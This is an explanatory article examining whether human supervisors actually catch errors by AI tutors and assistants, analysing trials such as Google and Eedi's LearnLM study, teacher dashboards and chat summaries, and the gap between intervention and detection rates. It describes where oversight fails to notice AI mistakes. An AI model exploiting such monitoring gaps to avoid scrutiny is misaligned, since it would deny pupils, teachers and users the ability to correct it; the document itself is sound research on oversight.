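# Does a human in the loop actually supervise AI tutors and assistants?

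## What is a human in the loop supposed to do for an AI tutor or assistant?

A human in the loop is a person whose job is to check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does while someone is using it. In Getting Smart's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Buzzword*, the retired education executive David Ross traces the phrase to 1990s weapon systems. Schools and technology companies now apply it to AI tutors, which teach a pupil through text or speech, and to AI assistants, which carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a table or filling a shopping basket. Both make mistakes, and the people who sell or adopt them often say the human in the loop will keep those mistakes from doing much damage.

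Oklahoma law requires educators to "initiate, supervise, and review" any AI interaction that affects a student's learning, according to the state's *Guidance and Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence in Oklahoma K-12 Schools* (2026). Third Space Learning, a British company whose maths tutor is a voice AI called Skye, says in *Human in the Loop*, an article for schools, that its approach protects each pupil "just as carefully as if a live tutor were in the room". Google tells users "You're in control" in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, a help page for a feature that clicks through websites on their behalf, and calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk". OpenAI made nearly the same promise, "you're always in control", in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), and repeats it in a newer help page, *ChatGPT agent*.

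Only Third Space Learning claims a result here, and its claim is strong. Oklahoma imposes a duty, while Google passes one to its users. It tells them that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases, and that its own safeguards "aren't intended to replace your monitoring".

### Who supervises, and what the job involves

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Third Space Learning is therefore the provider of Skye, and a school that books sessions is the deployer. The pupil is the user, meaning the person who talks to the AI. Someone at home who uses Gemini to buy trainers is also a user, but in that case there is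 no deployer, only Google as the provider.

Oklahoma wants the supervisor to be a school employee, Third Space Learning relies on school staff and its own team, and Google relies on the user. Supervising is harder for a teacher than for a user, who at least knows what they asked for. The teacher has to work out what happened between a child and the AI without having taken part in the exchange.

Engineers were studying this kind of work, which they called supervisory control, decades before chatbots. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, used the term for the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. It described a five-step cycle in which the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes when necessary, and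 learns from the experience to plan better. Sheridan's *Automation* lists diagnosing problems as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. This distinction is helpful because a person can watch a screen closely without realising that anything is wrong.

The simplest example in the 1984 report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button. The operator has one door to watch, in plain view, and a button that works at once. A teacher whose pupils are each in a private conversation with an AI tutor has none of these advantages. Sheridan and Hennessy recognized that when a system is complex and acts partly by itself, its supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in it. They wanted designers to compensate by giving the supervisor exactly the information needed for a decision and by drawing attention to conditions such as failures.

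### Five ways to put a person in the loop

**The human can approve each message before it goes out.** The AI writes a draft, and a person sends, edits or discards it. On paper, this is the tightest arrangement, because nothing reaches the pupil without a human decision. Many products for teachers work this way with lesson materials. Ross looked at tools such as Khanmigo, Brisk and MagicSchool and found mostly options for teachers to edit texts, quizzes and feedback. These options let teachers check worksheets and comments, but leave open who checks a live conversation between a pupil and an AI.

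Supervision also takes time. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn't Optional in the Classroom* describes a study in which seven middle school teachers used ChatGPT to tailor maths word problems to their students' interests and kept having to repair the results. Candace Walkington, who led the study, told EdSurge that the effort had not shrunk in three years, even with training. A product can require a teacher's approval, but it can hardly make the teacher read what they are approving. The grading tool Co-Grader will not export grades to Google Classroom until the teacher clicks an approval button. Its co-founder told Ross that the click means the teacher has gone through the feedback, but a teacher can click without reading it.

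A human in the loop may watch live, which means being present, or able to listen in or follow on a screen, while the AI talks to the user. New York City's schools chancellor, Samuels, allows high school students to use certain career-training AI tools only "with teacher supervision" (*A Note from Chancellor Samuels*). Third Space Learning calls this person the Timeslot Supervisor, normally a member of school staff in the room, or a parent when the school has arranged lessons at home.

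Schools often want an AI tutor so that the teacher can attend to other students, which is in tension with asking the teacher to supervise it. Samuels says the city's AI pilots let a teacher concentrate on one small group while other students get help from the software. EducationHQ reported that the head of the New South Wales education department said its chatbot, NSWEduChat, would give students a "safe & teacher-led environment". Yet the department's *Student use of NSWEduChat* explains how pupils from Year 5 upwards can log in from home, and the safety measures it describes there are content filters. In a video on the same page, a principal likens the chatbot to a teacher's helper "while you're working with other groups". These uses may be sensible teaching, but the teacher is not supervising the chat live.

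One job is to answer alerts from software that scans the conversations and calls a person when something looks wrong. A separate AI runs alongside Skye's sessions and looks for warning signs, which Third Space Learning sorts into five categories. A safeguarding disclosure, such as a child describing abuse, triggers an immediate alert. Distress and frustration go into a daily report.

One role for the human is to review records after a session. Third Space Learning records and transcribes every session, and a school can ask for any recording, which the company calls complete transparency. But recordings provide supervision only if someone reviews them, and by then the pupil has already heard the answer. The reviewer can still correct the pupil the next day, or get the product changed so that the next pupil hears a better answer.

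**The user can supervise an assistant by confirming its actions.** The assistant asks for permission before a step that matters, which the trade site 9to5Google describes as "putting the user in the loop at key moments". Google aims to have Gemini ask before it sends a message, submits a form or changes the user's data, and Gemini may leave the final step of a payment to the user. OpenAI's 2025 launch combined confirmation with Watch Mode, which required the user to actively oversee tasks such as sending email as they happened.

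With alerts and confirmations, software determines what the person sees. No adult receives a worrying remark if the scanner misses it, and the user isn't asked to confirm a purchase if the assistant fails to recognise that a click will buy something. Google lists completing a purchase without the user's permission among the mistakes Gemini might make. Chrome checks the address against a fixed list for a handful of sensitive sites, such as banks, according to 9to5Google, but the agent "will try to pause" before making a purchase or sending a message.

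### Teachers as designers

Having teachers help build a product is often also called keeping a human in the loop, though it provides no supervision while the product is in use. In the UK government's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, a press release from January 2026, ministers promised "safe AI tutoring tools co-created with teachers". By April, in the UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, they were promising both tools that teachers help to design and trials in schools "under teacher supervision", which a reader could easily mistake for a single safeguard.

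Third Space Learning's article also fails to separate design from supervision in use. Most of it concerns design. Former teachers wrote the curriculum, the slides and the hints that Skye gives after a wrong answer, and they revise Skye's replies when a school reports a confusing explanation. Supervision in use comes near the end, where the company mentions staff supervision during sessions, automatic alerts and recordings. The company bases its comparison with a live tutor on teachers being in charge of "scheduling, content guardrails, and any flagged issues". Scheduling is timetabling and guardrails are part of design, so only the flagged issues involve supervision in use, whereas a live tutor hears every sentence the pupil says.

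In Sheridan's terms, the teachers who build Skye are planning, instructing and learning, but they do not monitor a particular child's session or intervene in it. Their work still matters for safety, and may well do more for it than the supervisor does. If Skye can display only slides that the company has approved, it cannot show a child a violent image. But that protection comes from the design, and would work just as well with nobody in the loop.

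### Which harms, and who could notice them

The harms at issue are wrong teaching, missed signs of distress, unsafe advice and unwanted actions. They look very different to a supervisor.

Oklahoma's guidance warns that AI models frequently produce plausible but invented information. A pupil who has just learned a false rule for dividing fractions has no reason to raise a hand, so the mistake can easily go unnoticed. Third Space Learning's *Safeguarding Policy and Procedures* (2026) gives three situations in which the Timeslot Supervisor might have to handle a safeguarding problem, and each begins with an upset child or with Skye sending for help. That is reasonable in a child protection policy, but it shows that an adult's presence in the room does little to catch bad maths. Somebody has to follow the lesson and know the subject to do that.

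A distressed child may be in tears without saying anything alarming, and Skye, which receives only audio, cannot see the tears or a bruise. The company therefore calls the adult in the room the primary safeguard. Other signs appear only in what the child says, sometimes only across several sessions. For example, the policy treats a pupil's repeated mentions of being hungry as a possible sign of neglect.

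Someone has to read the chat to catch unsafe advice. If a pupil asks a homework chatbot how to lose weight fast and gets a dangerous answer, a teacher at the front of the class sees only that the pupil is typing. A user who is watching the screen may see an unwanted action, such as a wrong order or an email to the wrong person, before it happens.

### Three things that have to happen

A supervisor prevents harm only if three things happen in order. The supervisor has to see or hear the harmful output, then notice the problem, and then someone with the authority to act has to do so in time. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the EU's own privacy watchdog, similarly defines human oversight of automated decisions as active involvement in monitoring the system and evaluating its decisions, together with the ability to intervene.

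The chain can be written as a product:

share of harms stopped = share seen × share of those noticed × share of those acted on in time

In a hypothetical school, an AI tutor has 1,000 harmful chats in a year. Teachers open 10% of all chats, and harmful ones are as likely to be opened as any other, so teachers see 100 of them. They notice the problem in half of those 100 and act in time on 80% of the 50 they notice. Having a human in the loop therefore stops 40 of the 1,000 harms, or 4%.

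The weakest step limits the overall figure. If these teachers noticed every problem in the chats they opened, the figure would rise only to 8%. If they instead acted in time on everything they noticed, it would reach 5%. Opening every chat would raise it to 40%, but only if they still noticed half the problems with ten times as much to read. That is doubtful, especially as people tend to watch less closely when a machine is usually right. Good alerts could help by raising the share of harmful chats that teachers see, without making them open more chats overall.

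How quickly a human must step in depends on the harm. A teacher can correct a muddled explanation of fractions the next morning, but a disclosure of abuse may not be able to wait that long. Third Space Learning's documents differ on how fast it responds. The company says on its web pages that it escalates the most serious concerns to the school's safeguarding lead immediately. In its policy, it commits to telling the school as soon as practical, "normally within 24 hours", although staff are to phone the school or the emergency services if a child is in immediate danger. With assistants, a human may have no chance to intervene. Google warns in *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* that users may not be able to stop a scheduled action that runs while they are offline.

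The human's need for authority is easy to overlook. The law firm DLA Piper, discussing a later EDPS checklist, says the person needs authority, competence, independence, time and information, and adds little without them. Many teachers have not been told what their role is. Tech Policy Press cites a 2026 Gallup poll in which only 18% of US teachers reported formal guidance from school administrators on how to use AI tools.

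### Intervening is not the same as detecting

A supervisor's intervention rate is the share of the AI's outputs or actions that the supervisor changes, rejects or interrupts, for any reason. It is easy to confuse with the detection rate, which is the share of the AI's errors or harmful outputs that the supervisor notices.

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 messages to pupils, and 20 of them contain a mathematical mistake. One tutor changes 50 messages, 45 to make the tone friendlier and 5 to fix a mistake. Another tutor changes only the same 5 mistaken messages. Their intervention rates are 5% and 0.5%, but both caught 5 of the 20 mistakes, a detection rate of 25%. A low intervention rate on its own could mean either that the AI is very good or that the supervisor has stopped reading.

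Companies can calculate the intervention rate directly from their logs. To calculate the detection rate, someone has to know how many errors the messages contained. That requires either an expert to review the same messages independently or a tester to insert known errors among them.

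## What happens when a tutor must approve every message the AI drafts?

Google and Eedi, a British online maths platform, tried this arrangement in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. Seventeen tutors checked every message that LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching, drafted for a pupil. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports that the tutors sent about three quarters of the drafts unchanged, and that a review found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Pupils did at least as well as with a human tutor alone.

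These results are encouraging, and there is good reason to think the tutors were paying attention. The share of the AI's mistakes they caught is still unknown, because the search for mistakes covered only the messages the tutors had changed.

### How the trial worked

The 165 pupils were 13 to 15 years old and used Eedi in maths lessons for an hour a week. They worked through short units of multiple-choice questions and got help when they answered the first question of a unit wrong. For 91 of them, the help was a pre-written hint about the misunderstanding behind their answer. The other 74 chatted with a tutor. At the start of each chat, the platform randomly assigned the tutor either to write every message or to supervise LearnLM. The pupil's screen looked the same either way.

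In a supervised chat, LearnLM drafted one reply at a time. The tutor could approve it, edit it or write a new one, and was told to keep revising until they were happy to send the message as their own.

The platform made LearnLM's task fairly easy by supplying the question, the pupil's wrong answer, the misunderstanding that probably lay behind it and an explanation of the correct answer. LearnLM then had to write a short message that would lead the pupil to spot the mistake. A general chatbot that answers whatever a pupil types doesn't have this information, so its error rate could be much higher. The team also warns that the trial offers limited evidence about subjects such as history or literature.

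The table gives the team's estimates of how often pupils succeeded after each kind of help. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true figures with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model.

| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second try | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
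| Got any question in the unit right after the help | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

Chatting with a tutor clearly beat reading a hint. The only gap worth discussing between supervised LearnLM and the human tutor is in the next-unit result, where LearnLM was ahead by 5.5 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +12.4). The team estimates a 93.6% probability that LearnLM really did better. That is promising for a small trial, though the interval includes zero.

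No pupil chatted with LearnLM unsupervised. As a reader commented under Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children*, the pupils in effect had two tutors, so the trial can't show what the supervision added or how LearnLM would have done without it. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* nevertheless took the results to suggest that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". In a November 2025 press release, Eedi's chief impact officer, Bibi Groot, said the team had found that its human-in-the-loop model "is safer". To find that out, the team would have needed to test LearnLM without a supervisor, or at least to count the human tutors' mistakes. Eedi has since described the trial more modestly, as a small first study and not definitive proof.

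### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors approved 2,691 (74.4%) unchanged. They edited or rewrote the other 926. Some edits changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji. The paper's headline figure of 76.4% counts these as approvals. The median edit changed 59 characters, or a few words.

Tutors most often edited messages to fix the pacing (44.3% of edits), because LearnLM tended to keep asking probing questions after the pupil had understood. One tutor described a child whose attitude was "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another 19.5% of edits adjusted the tone, for example by greeting a pupil the tutor had helped before.

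The paper's main text presents pacing and tone as the two main reasons tutors edited drafts. In an appendix, the team lists another reason that was more common than tone. About 310 messages, or 33.6% of edits, were changed to improve "factual or contextual clarity". In the team's example, LearnLM drafted a question about what subtracting 0 from 20 means in this context, and the tutor changed it to ask how many students are in the class. The draft contained nothing false, but a tutor who edits for clarity has to compare the draft with the problem on the pupil's screen, which is also how a tutor would find a factual error.

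The paper's approval figure of 76.4% is the one to use, although Eedi's press release gives a higher one, 82.3% "with no or minimal (1-2 character) edits". The higher figure does not appear in the paper, and even counting every edit of up to ten characters as minimal would raise the share to only 78.9%. It is probably a mistake. According to the paper, 17.7% of the edits changed ten characters or fewer, and someone may have misread that as the share of drafts that needed real changes, then subtracted it from 100 to get 82.3%.

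### Five errors, all in edited messages

The five factual errors were small. In one draft, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2. In another, it used a foreign word for "triangle" in an English sentence. The rest misstated a detail of the exercise or the pupil's answer, such as a draft that described the pupil as choosing "Certain" when the answer was "Impossible".

Mistakes like these are easy to miss because most of the five drafts read well, and a tutor had to look back at the question or the pupil's answer to spot the error. Correcting the highest common factor took only one character, so that draft is among the 76.4% that supposedly needed little or no editing, despite its mathematical error.

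The LearnLM Team and Eedi write that they audited "the full corpus" of messages, but they don't describe anyone rereading any of the 2,691 approved drafts to check whether they were correct. They describe only counting those drafts. For the 926 drafts that tutors changed, they had another AI model sort the edits by purpose, refined the categories themselves, and asked two expert tutors to check each pair of original and edited messages. They then searched this coded set for harmful or wrong content. The results section likewise describes a review of the "edits and re-writes", and the appendix on errors describes tutors flagging them during the coding. All five errors come from edited drafts.

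The published error rate of 0.1% therefore divides the errors found in 926 messages by all 3,617. Any error that a tutor overlooked went to the pupil in an approved message, which nobody checked again. If 1% of the approved drafts contained an error, 27 errors reached pupils and the tutors caught 5 out of 32, or 16%. If none did, the tutors caught all 5. The published results are consistent with either case.

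The absence of harmful content is easier to trust, because a qualified teacher is unlikely to approve something abusive or dangerous in a chat about fractions but could easily miss a wrong number.

Others have treated 0.1% as a measurement of the AI. Google's *Our latest commitments in AI and learning* says that "only 0.1% of all messages" contained factual errors, and a Google product page repeats the claim. *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, a mostly admiring outside commentary by No More Marking, uses the more exact 0.14% and estimates that an unsupervised chatbot would give each pupil about 12 errors a year, assuming 50 messages a lesson, five lessons a week and 35 weeks a year. No More Marking rightly worries about how these errors would affect pupils, since tutors edited out the ones they found in the trial. But 12 is a minimum, because it counts only the errors the tutors caught.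 If they caught only half of LearnLM's errors, the estimate doubles.

At 20 seconds each, one expert could check all 2,691 approved drafts for errors in about 15 hours. Even a random sample of 300 would help, because finding no errors in it would make an error rate above 1% unlikely. Eedi's *Launched* announces a second trial with 1,525 pupils in 10 schools, which gives Eedi and Google DeepMind another chance to check. Wherever tutors approve messages in that trial, someone should reread a sample of them.

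### Why the intervention rate can't fill the gap

The tutors changed a quarter of the messages, but that doesn't settle how many errors they caught. A little algebra shows why. Let p be the share of drafts that contain an error, and h the detection rate, assuming that tutors fix whatever errors they notice. Let f be the share of error-free drafts that the tutor changes anyway, say for pace or tone. Then:

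intervention rate = p·h + (1 − p)·f

If 0.1% of drafts contain an error, as published, and tutors change 25% of the error-free drafts for other reasons, a tutor who misses every error changes 24.98% of all drafts, compared with 25.08% for one who catches every error. Over 3,617 drafts, that is a difference of about four messages, while chance alone would typically move the total by about 26 in either direction. The real gap would be even smaller, because a tutor who overlooks an error will sometimes rewrite that message for another reason.

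The team sorted the edits by purpose, which gives a more useful figure. Tutors corrected errors in 5 of 3,617 drafts, or 0.14%. This is p·h, the share of drafts that contained an error (p) multiplied by the share of those errors that tutors caught (h). The result would be the same if 0.14% of drafts contained an error and tutors caught all of them, or if 1.4% did and tutors caught a tenth. In the second case, about 45 errors would have reached pupils. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring p separately.

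The intervention rate is a better measure of a tutor's supervision when the AI makes more errors. If a fifth of the drafts were wrong and tutors changed only 5% of the good ones, the rate would be 4% for a tutor who missed every error and 24% for one who caught them all. A manager could easily tell those two apart. As the AI improves, the gap between them shrinks and they become harder to distinguish.

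### Good conditions for paying attention

The high rate of edits shows that the tutors were reading the drafts. They made substantial changes to hundreds of them, such as slowing down the lesson or fixing its tone, which they couldn't have done by clicking "approve" without looking. But the edit rate doesn't measure what share of the AI's errors they caught.

The tutors also worked in conditions that few schools or companies would reproduce. All 17 were qualified teachers, and 15 had at least six years' experience. Chats were short, and each tutor reviewed on average only about 213 drafts over the seven weeks, or 30 a week. They switched between supervising LearnLM and tutoring pupils themselves, often within the same hour. That probably helped them stay attentive, since attention tends to fade during long, unbroken monitoring.

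LearnLM's faults may also have helped keep tutors attentive. About one draft in four needed a change, so tutors had a practical reason to read each one. If Google trains the model to end the conversation once a pupil has understood, tutors will make fewer of their most common edits and will have much less reason to read closely. Better pacing would be good for pupils, but it could make the remaining factual errors easier to miss.

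The tutors' average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5, and one tutor said she had become disappointed when a session came without AI suggestions. The paper doesn't report editing rates by week or by tutor, so we can't tell whether tutors edited less as their trust grew. It also doesn't report how long they looked at a draft before approving it.

### Supervising several pupils at once

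For tutoring companies, much of the appeal is that one tutor could serve more pupils. Fourteen of the 17 tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was that it let them support several pupils at once. The trial couldn't measure this because the tutors kept switching between the two kinds of work, so the team ran a small simulation afterwards.

Six tutors did their usual job while six others played pupils, opening a new chat every minute until the working tutor pressed a "HELP" button or a pupil had waited more than a minute. At that point, tutors writing their own messages had an average of 2.3 chats open, and tutors supervising LearnLM had 3.5. Supervised chats took longer, at 5.1 minutes compared with 3.9, which cancelled much of the gain. The team estimates that a tutor could handle 41 supervised chats an hour instead of 35 unassisted ones, cutting the cost per chat from about £1.00 to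 £0.86.

The estimate assumes a tutor could work for a full hour at the pace where they could no longer cope. A typical supervised chat had about eight turns. Even if LearnLM wrote only half of them, 41 chats an hour would mean a draft every 22 seconds. In that time, the tutor must read the pupil's latest reply, check the draft against the problem and make any changes. At that speed, a tutor would get through 213 drafts, the average for the whole trial, in under 80 minutes.

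The team calls the simulation informal, and it measured speed but not accuracy. Craig Barton, Eedi's head of education, goes further, writing for Eedi that AI can increase teachers' capacity "without compromising safety". But the safety figures come from tutors working at the trial's ordinary pace, while the capacity figures come from tutors pushed to their limit. Nobody has yet counted the errors tutors miss when they have three or four chats open.

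### When the AI only suggests

In two other trials, which divided the work differently, a person had to take an extra step before the AI's words reached a student.

In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested FeedbackWriter with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an economics course at the University of Michigan. For each item on the marking scheme, the AI highlights relevant sentences in a student's essay, judges whether the essay meets the requirement, and suggests a comment. The comment box starts empty to discourage over-reliance, so teaching assistants must insert the suggestion to use it. But the AI's judgement stands unless they change it.

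The assistants inserted AI suggestions for 51.3% of their comments and wrote the rest themselves or took them from a bank of comments from earlier semesters. They edited 806 comments after inserting them. They kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and reversed the rest. In interviews they said they formed their own view before looking at the AI's, and they saved no time overall, which fits with them reading the essays properly. But one assistant was glad that the AI erred on the strict side: "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something."

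Unlike the LearnLM team, Lu and colleagues had an expert judge some of the work independently. The expert spent more than 13 hours marking 60 essays against the scheme and disagreed with the AI on 15.4% of 2,100 judgements. If the expert was correct and the AI did about equally well on the other essays, the AI's error rate, p, is 15.4%. Even if every flip corrected a real error, the assistants caught at most 11.3 ÷ 15.4, or 73%, of the AI's errors, so at least a quarter got through. This is a rough ceiling based on one expert and a small sample, and the true detection rate would be lower if some flips were mistakes. The LearnLM team's 3,617 logged decisions don't allow a similar estimate.

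The flip rate also varied between assignments. On first drafts, assistants flipped an average of 4.7 of the roughly 35 judgements per essay in the first assignment, but only 0.7 in the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to a clearer marking scheme, which is plausible. But a different group of assistants used the AI for each assignment, and the second group may have been more willing to accept its judgements.

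Students who received the AI-assisted feedback wrote revisions that scored half a standard deviation higher on a scoring system that used the same AI method. They did no better on a later test of what they had learned.

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Tutor CoPilot*, describe a tool that leaves still more to the tutor. The tutor writes the messages in an online maths chat and can press a button to have the AI suggest three replies based on different teaching strategies. The tutor can edit, replace or ignore these suggestions. In spring 2024 the researchers gave the tool to about half of 783 tutors working with just over 1,000 US students, most in primary school.

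The tutors used the tool in only 599 of the 2,014 sessions where they had it, or about 30%. Even so, access to it raised the share of sessions in which students passed a short closing quiz from 62% to 66%. For students of the lowest-rated tutors, the gain was 9 percentage points. The researchers found no significant effect on end-of-year test scores, though the trial lasted under two months and few students had much exposure to the tool.

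The difference that matters most for safety appears when the tutor is tired or busy. With LearnLM, the quickest way to answer a waiting pupil is to approve the draft, so an inattentive tutor can send the AI's mistake straight to the pupil. With Tutor CoPilot, a tutor who ignores the AI just keeps writing. A tutor who asks for help can still pick a bad suggestion, and the weaker tutors who gained most may also be the least able to recognise one. Wang and colleagues sorted the tutors' messages by teaching strategy, which doesn't show how many wrong suggestions reached pupils.

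Human tutors don't always write good messages either. Before Tutor CoPilot, tutors on the same platform often answered a mistake with little more than "Incorrect" or "Please try again."

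## What can a teacher see of a class talking to an AI tutor?

In the LearnLM trial, every message went to a tutor before it reached a pupil. A classroom teacher usually doesn't get messages first. Thirty pupils talk to the AI at once, and the teacher sees a conversation only by going to look at it, during the lesson or afterwards.

The products let teachers read pupils' conversations with the AI. Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the US non-profit Khan Academy, keeps full transcripts that a teacher can open. But one lesson can easily produce two hours of reading, so teachers need summaries and status displays. These help a teacher find pupils who are stuck or idle, but there is much less reason to expect them to reveal that the AI has explained something wrongly.

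### How a teacher opens a Khanmigo chat

Khan Academy's help page *How do I view my students' Khanmigo chat history?* describes how a teacher can read all of a pupil's past conversations with Khanmigo in full. The teacher opens the Roster tab, clicks on the pupil's name and then on "Chat history" to see a list of the conversations. Clicking on one opens it in a pop-up window. If the moderation software has flagged a conversation, a red notice appears under it in the list and the teacher gets an email.

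This access is about as complete as it could be, but it works one pupil at a time. To open one conversation for each of 30 pupils, a teacher has to click on each pupil's name, history tab and conversation, which adds up to 90 clicks.

Khan Academy also offers quicker alternatives to reading full transcripts. Usage reports show pupils' activity with Khanmigo, and assignment reports track who has finished a task. A tool named "Summarize Student Chat History" lists the topics a pupil discussed, such as "spider legs" and "multiplication". A teacher can learn from this list that a pupil talked about multiplication, but has to read the full transcript to find out whether Khanmigo explained it correctly.

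### Two hours of reading for one lesson

Suppose 30 pupils each exchange 40 messages with an AI tutor in a lesson, counting both sides, and the average message has 25 words. The teacher would have 1,200 messages, or 30,000 words, to read, which would take two hours at 250 words a minute. For a teacher with five such classes in a day, the reading would take ten hours.

These numbers are invented, but data from real classrooms suggest they are only somewhat high. In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,479 pupil conversations on Colleague AI, a US platform where teachers set up AI chats for their classes, and found an average of about 23 messages per conversation. In *When Scaffolding Breaks*, Myung, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave South Korean pupils aged 13 and 14 an AI helper for writing in English. Pupils sent an average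 of 59.5 messages per writing exercise, and each exercise took about five lessons. The AI replied to every message, so each pupil's chat averaged about 24 messages per lesson, including replies.

With 24 messages instead of 40, the reading falls to 18,000 words, or 72 minutes. That is still longer than the Korean school's 45-minute lessons. It could also be an underestimate, because 25 words per message is short, and teachers who tried Colleague AI complained that its replies were too long.

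A teacher could read a sample of the conversations. In the original example, 15 minutes is enough to read 3,750 words, or slightly less than four pupils' conversations, so the teacher would read each pupil's conversation about once every eight lessons. If the AI misleads a pupil today, the teacher has roughly a one-in-eight chance of reading that conversation, so even a teacher who recognised every mistake they read would miss about seven in eight mistakes.

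University teachers have the same problem. Ma, Ren and colleagues (2026) worked with instructors and students in Japan to design a better way to follow AI use in programming courses (*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions*). They concluded that reading full chat logs across many students was impractical in everyday teaching. In the introductory course that supplied their test data, 22 students produced 230 sessions with the AI.

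### How often do teachers look?

No company or research team appears to have published how often teachers open their pupils' transcripts. This is the most important missing figure for classroom supervision, because teachers can't spot mistakes in conversations they never open.

The closest available data cover teachers' own use of AI. *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (Esbenshade, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked 2,891 teachers who used Colleague AI in 12 Washington State school districts between September and December 2025. Over the four months, the average teacher had 12 sessions, totaling 3.7 hours, and sent 143 messages. Lesson planning made up at least 60% of use in every district. All the usage measures count teachers' own exchanges with the AI, so they can't show whether a teacher ever read a pupil's chat.

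Reading the transcripts of one lesson a week for one class, at two hours each, would take 30 hours over a 15-week term, about eight times the 3.7 hours the average teacher spent on the platform for all purposes. The comparison is rough because the platform counts only the time between a teacher's first and last exchange with the AI in each session, which could miss time spent reading. But it would be surprising if many teachers spent another 26 hours reading transcripts.

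Providers could easily measure how often teachers read students' conversations. A transcript has to load before a teacher can read it, so a company could log each opening and publish the share of conversations that an adult opened within, say, a week. It should report flagged and unflagged conversations separately, since an email alert gives teachers a reason to look. It should also record how long each transcript stayed open, because a teacher who closes a 1,000-word conversation after ten seconds hasn't read it.

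### What a summary leaves out

When a class produces too much text for a teacher to read, an AI can condense it. Colleague AI writes a short summary of each pupil's conversation and combines many conversations into a class report that lists the questions pupils asked most.

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a Teaching Partner*, tested both during a seven-week pilot with 21 teachers in spring 2025. Teachers rated more than 140 conversation summaries "yes", "partially" or "no" on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and usefulness. Half the summaries got five yeses, and only four got more than one "no". Teachers found 90% of the summaries clear.

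The summaries did less well on accuracy. Teachers rated about two-thirds of them accurate and found at least a minor inaccuracy in the other third. In a class of 30, that would be about ten summaries, and a teacher who hadn't read the transcripts wouldn't know which ones. Four of the report's nine authors work for Colleague AI, but a company is unlikely to invent a result like this to promote itself.

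Some of the summaries' weaknesses matter for safety. They represented pupils' frustration with the AI poorly, and that frustration can be a sign that the AI is failing them. Myung and colleagues coded the messages of 15 pupils and found that the weakest writers expressed confusion or annoyance about 11 times per writing exercise, compared with about 4 times for the strongest. Often a pupil kept answering "I don't know" while the AI kept offering hints. A teacher would want to know about that pupil quickly. Colleague AI's reports also tended to describe pupils as less engaged and in need of extra help when they were curious and testing the AI's limits.

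The class reports were no more accurate. Teachers rated 53% of them completely accurate and the rest partly accurate, but 94% of teachers found them useful for planning lessons. Teachers especially liked the list of common questions. If 12 pupils ask why a minus times a minus makes a plus, the teacher can explain it to everyone the next day without opening a transcript.

An accurate summary can still hide an error by the AI tutor. The pilot's teachers judged accuracy by whether a summary matched the conversation, which doesn't show whether the tutor's maths was right.

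Suppose an AI tutor tells a pupil to keep the inequality sign the same way round when dividing both sides by a negative number. The pupil applies this to −2x < 6 and gets x < −3 instead of x > −3. The AI says "well done", and the pupil solves three more the same way. An accurate summary might read: "Practised linear inequalities. Needed help at first, then solved four in a row." The teacher would probably take that as good news.

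The AI that writes the summary could report the mistake. But if it is the same model as the tutor, or a similar one, it may well share the misunderstanding. Even if it detects the mistake, it may leave it out because the summary is only a few sentences long. The pilot's ratings don't measure how often a summary would report such a mistake, because no one asked the teachers to check the tutor's explanations.

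People may trust summaries more than they should. Ma and colleagues showed six instructors a prototype that described each session, sorted the student's questions into types and listed possible risks, such as relying on the AI for direct answers. All six agreed it was trustworthy, but they couldn't check its output because it didn't show what the student had typed or what the AI had replied. One instructor asked for an option to inspect the details for students at risk. The researchers warn that the summaries and risk signals may be incomplete or wrong.

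### Watching during the lesson

In a live lesson, a teacher has even less time to read. A teacher who did nothing else in a 45-minute lesson with 30 pupils could give each pupil 90 seconds.

Teachers in the Colleague AI pilot asked for simple signals rather than more text. Their dashboard showed whether each pupil had started, was working or had finished, when the pupil was last active, and how many messages they had sent. Pupils could call the teacher into a chat, and the teacher could press a button for an instant summary. Teachers in the log study by Liu and colleagues said that early lessons without a dashboard or summaries had been hard to supervise.

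Other teachers want much the same. In summer 2026, Riahi, Li and colleagues had 27 US middle school teachers build their own classroom chatbots, then asked them what a dashboard should show (*Will It Teach as Intended?*, 2026). The teachers wanted to see who was struggling and at which step, without too much information. They had spent only about an hour with the tool and hadn't tried it with pupils, but the request makes sense for anyone teaching a full class.

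The same workshops gave teachers a good reason to check what a chatbot says. The researchers found that the chatbots' test replies fitted the rules teachers had set in only 70.4% of cases and the purpose they had stated in 59.3%.

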